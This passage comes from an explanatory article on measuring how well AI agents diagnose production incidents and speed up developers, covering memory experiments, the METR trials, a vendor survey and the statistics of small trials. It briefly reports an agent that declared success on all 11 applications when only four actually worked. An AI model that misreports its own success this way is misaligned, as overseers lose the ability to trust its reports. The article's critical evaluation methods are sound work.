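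The team's October paper, *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), describes a fairer test. After each successful repair, the agent writes a playbook and a small program that checks for signs of the same fault. The researchers let it build up this memory over 50 incidents, then stopped further learning and tested it on 30 new incidents with familiar root causes but different details, and on 30 with unfamiliar causes.

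For incidents with familiar causes, memory cut the median repair time from 9 minutes 44 seconds to 4 minutes 42 seconds. But the agent fully resolved 18 of the 30 incidents with memory and 19 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Each incident combined several faults, and sometimes the agent repaired only some of them. For incidents with unfamiliar causes, it resolved 17 of 30 both with and without memory, and repairs took about the same time. Its checks brought up irrelevant playbooks in nine of those incidents, but the agent recognized that they didn't apply.

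The form of the memory made a big difference. In a separate comparison, an agent that could search the raw records of past incidents often took much longer than an agent with no memory. Once it found a record that looked relevant, it tended to stick with that record's explanation even when later evidence pointed to a different one. A company could therefore make its agent worse by simply giving it access to every old ticket.

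Memory mainly saved time in these tests, possibly because an agent can work out how a demonstration application fits together by examining it. Memory may matter more in a real company, where an agent may not be able to find some of the facts it needs by examining the systems.

Local knowledge also goes out of date. A note that a service crashes without a certain setting is helpful until someone rewrites the service. After that, the agent may waste time on the setting or put it back. Someone has to maintain the agent's memory, and the cost of the agent should include that work.

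Li and colleagues also compared two agents on getting 11 applications running from their source code. One decided for itself when it had finished, while the other needed approval from a separate judging agent. Without the judge, the agent declared success on all 11 applications, but only four worked. With the judge, all 11 worked, although the average time rose from 46 to 107 minutes. This is a good reason to ask who judged success before trusting a company's figures.

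### Developers working in familiar code

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks in repositories they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. According to Jackson (2026), the developers also said the tools did worse in more complex environments.

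The trial is now outdated because its tools were far weaker than current agents. But its finding about people's impressions still matters, since companies often estimate time savings by asking their engineers.

METR (2026) published an update in February, based on a second trial that began in August 2025. The trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

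| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with no effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these figures. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't help with the rest, the true saving is 20%. But if the developer holds back those four tasks, the trial will find no saving.

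METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable for these reasons. METR's later pilot avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks by giving everyone the same one.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software. Of these leaders, 81% reported an outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, and 93% said that an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose the root cause of a problem. They said their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing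 code.

The debugging company Undo commissioned the survey. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) says that an independent firm, Coleman Parkes, carried it out. However, Undo sells tools for finding root causes, so it benefits from the message that debugging is now the bottleneck.

The 93% figure is also a poor measure of how often agents are wrong, because it includes any company that had even one misdiagnosis. If AI misdiagnosed only 1% of problems and a company used it on 250, the chance of at least one misdiagnosis would be 92% (1 − 0.99^250). The hours are hard to interpret too, because they come from managers and Stokel-Walker gives no pre-AI figure for comparison. The survey is fair evidence that these problems are widespread in large companies, but it can't show that AI made debugging slower.

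### A trial on a company's own incidents

A company that wants to know whether an agent will work on its systems has to test it there. The company can start with past incidents, because it already knows their causes. It should use every incident from a set period, or a random sample, so that staff don't just choose the memorable ones.

A model tested on past incidents must not have seen the answers. Incidents from after its training data ends are safest, but the company's own records are a bigger risk than the training data. The repair may be in the code history, and the explanation may be in a ticket, chat thread or playbook that someone wrote the next day. The company has to restore all of these to how they were when the alarm fired, along with the telemetry an engineer could have seen at the time. It can then rerun the incidents whenever it changes the model, the model's access or the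 playbooks. Google's *AI in SRE* describes a similar approach, with nightly tests that draw on records of how people handled operations.

Next, the agent should investigate live incidents in parallel with engineers, with read-only access. The engineers shouldn't see its answer until they have recorded their own. Otherwise they might adopt its theory, and their agreement would be mistaken for confirmation. Withholding a diagnosis that could help would be wrong during a serious outage, so the company might release the agent's answer after 30 minutes and note that it did so.

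People who didn't work on the incident should grade both diagnoses without knowing which came from the agent. The diagnoses may first need a common format, because an agent's writing style can reveal which one it wrote. The graders also need a better standard than whether the explanation sounds right, such as whether the failure stopped after the repair and did not return for a month.

*ARGUS* (2026), a study of an agent for diagnosing failures, has useful grading criteria: whether the diagnosis names the exact fault, whether evidence supports every claim, and whether an engineer could carry out the recommended repair as written. The company also has to decide in advance how to treat partial answers, such as a list of three possible causes with the right one last.

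The company can run the agent several times on each past incident to see how consistent its results are. It shouldn't treat five runs on each of 40 incidents as 200 independent cases, because the agent will tend to succeed or fail on the same incidents each time.

The costs should include the time engineers spend reviewing every report, and any releases that fail because of a wrong diagnosis. Setting up access can be a project in itself, as Salem found at LaunchDarkly. The company should also measure how long it takes to restore service, since a diagnosis in four minutes saves little time if the engineer needs an hour to check it.

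A small trial leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the agent makes one attempt at each of 40 incidents and gets 37 right, or 92.5%. With p as the observed success rate, n as the number of incidents and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

= (0.973 ± 0.095) / 1.096

≈ 80% to 97%

The agent might therefore fail on one incident in five or on about one in 38. The simpler method, the observed rate plus or minus its margin of error, would give an upper limit above 100%. With 370 correct out of 400, the interval would narrow to about 89% to 95%. A team with as many alarms as Kiro's could collect 400 cases in under two months, but a small company might need years. The calculation assumes that the incidents are independent and that future ones will be similar. If the 40 include ten repeats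 of one fault, the true uncertainty is larger.

Comparing the agent with engineers takes even more cases. Suppose both are right on 33 of the 40 incidents, only the agent on four, only the engineers on two, and neither on one. The agent is right on 37 and the engineers on 35, but only the six incidents where they differ are evidence of which is better. If the two were equally good, the agent would still be right on at least four of those six about a third of the time.

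Rare harm is even harder to rule out. If the agent recommends no dangerous action in 40 incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, or about 17 dangerous recommendations in a month with 250 investigations. The company could reasonably use such an agent to advise engineers, but it would need much more evidence before letting the agent change the live system without approval.
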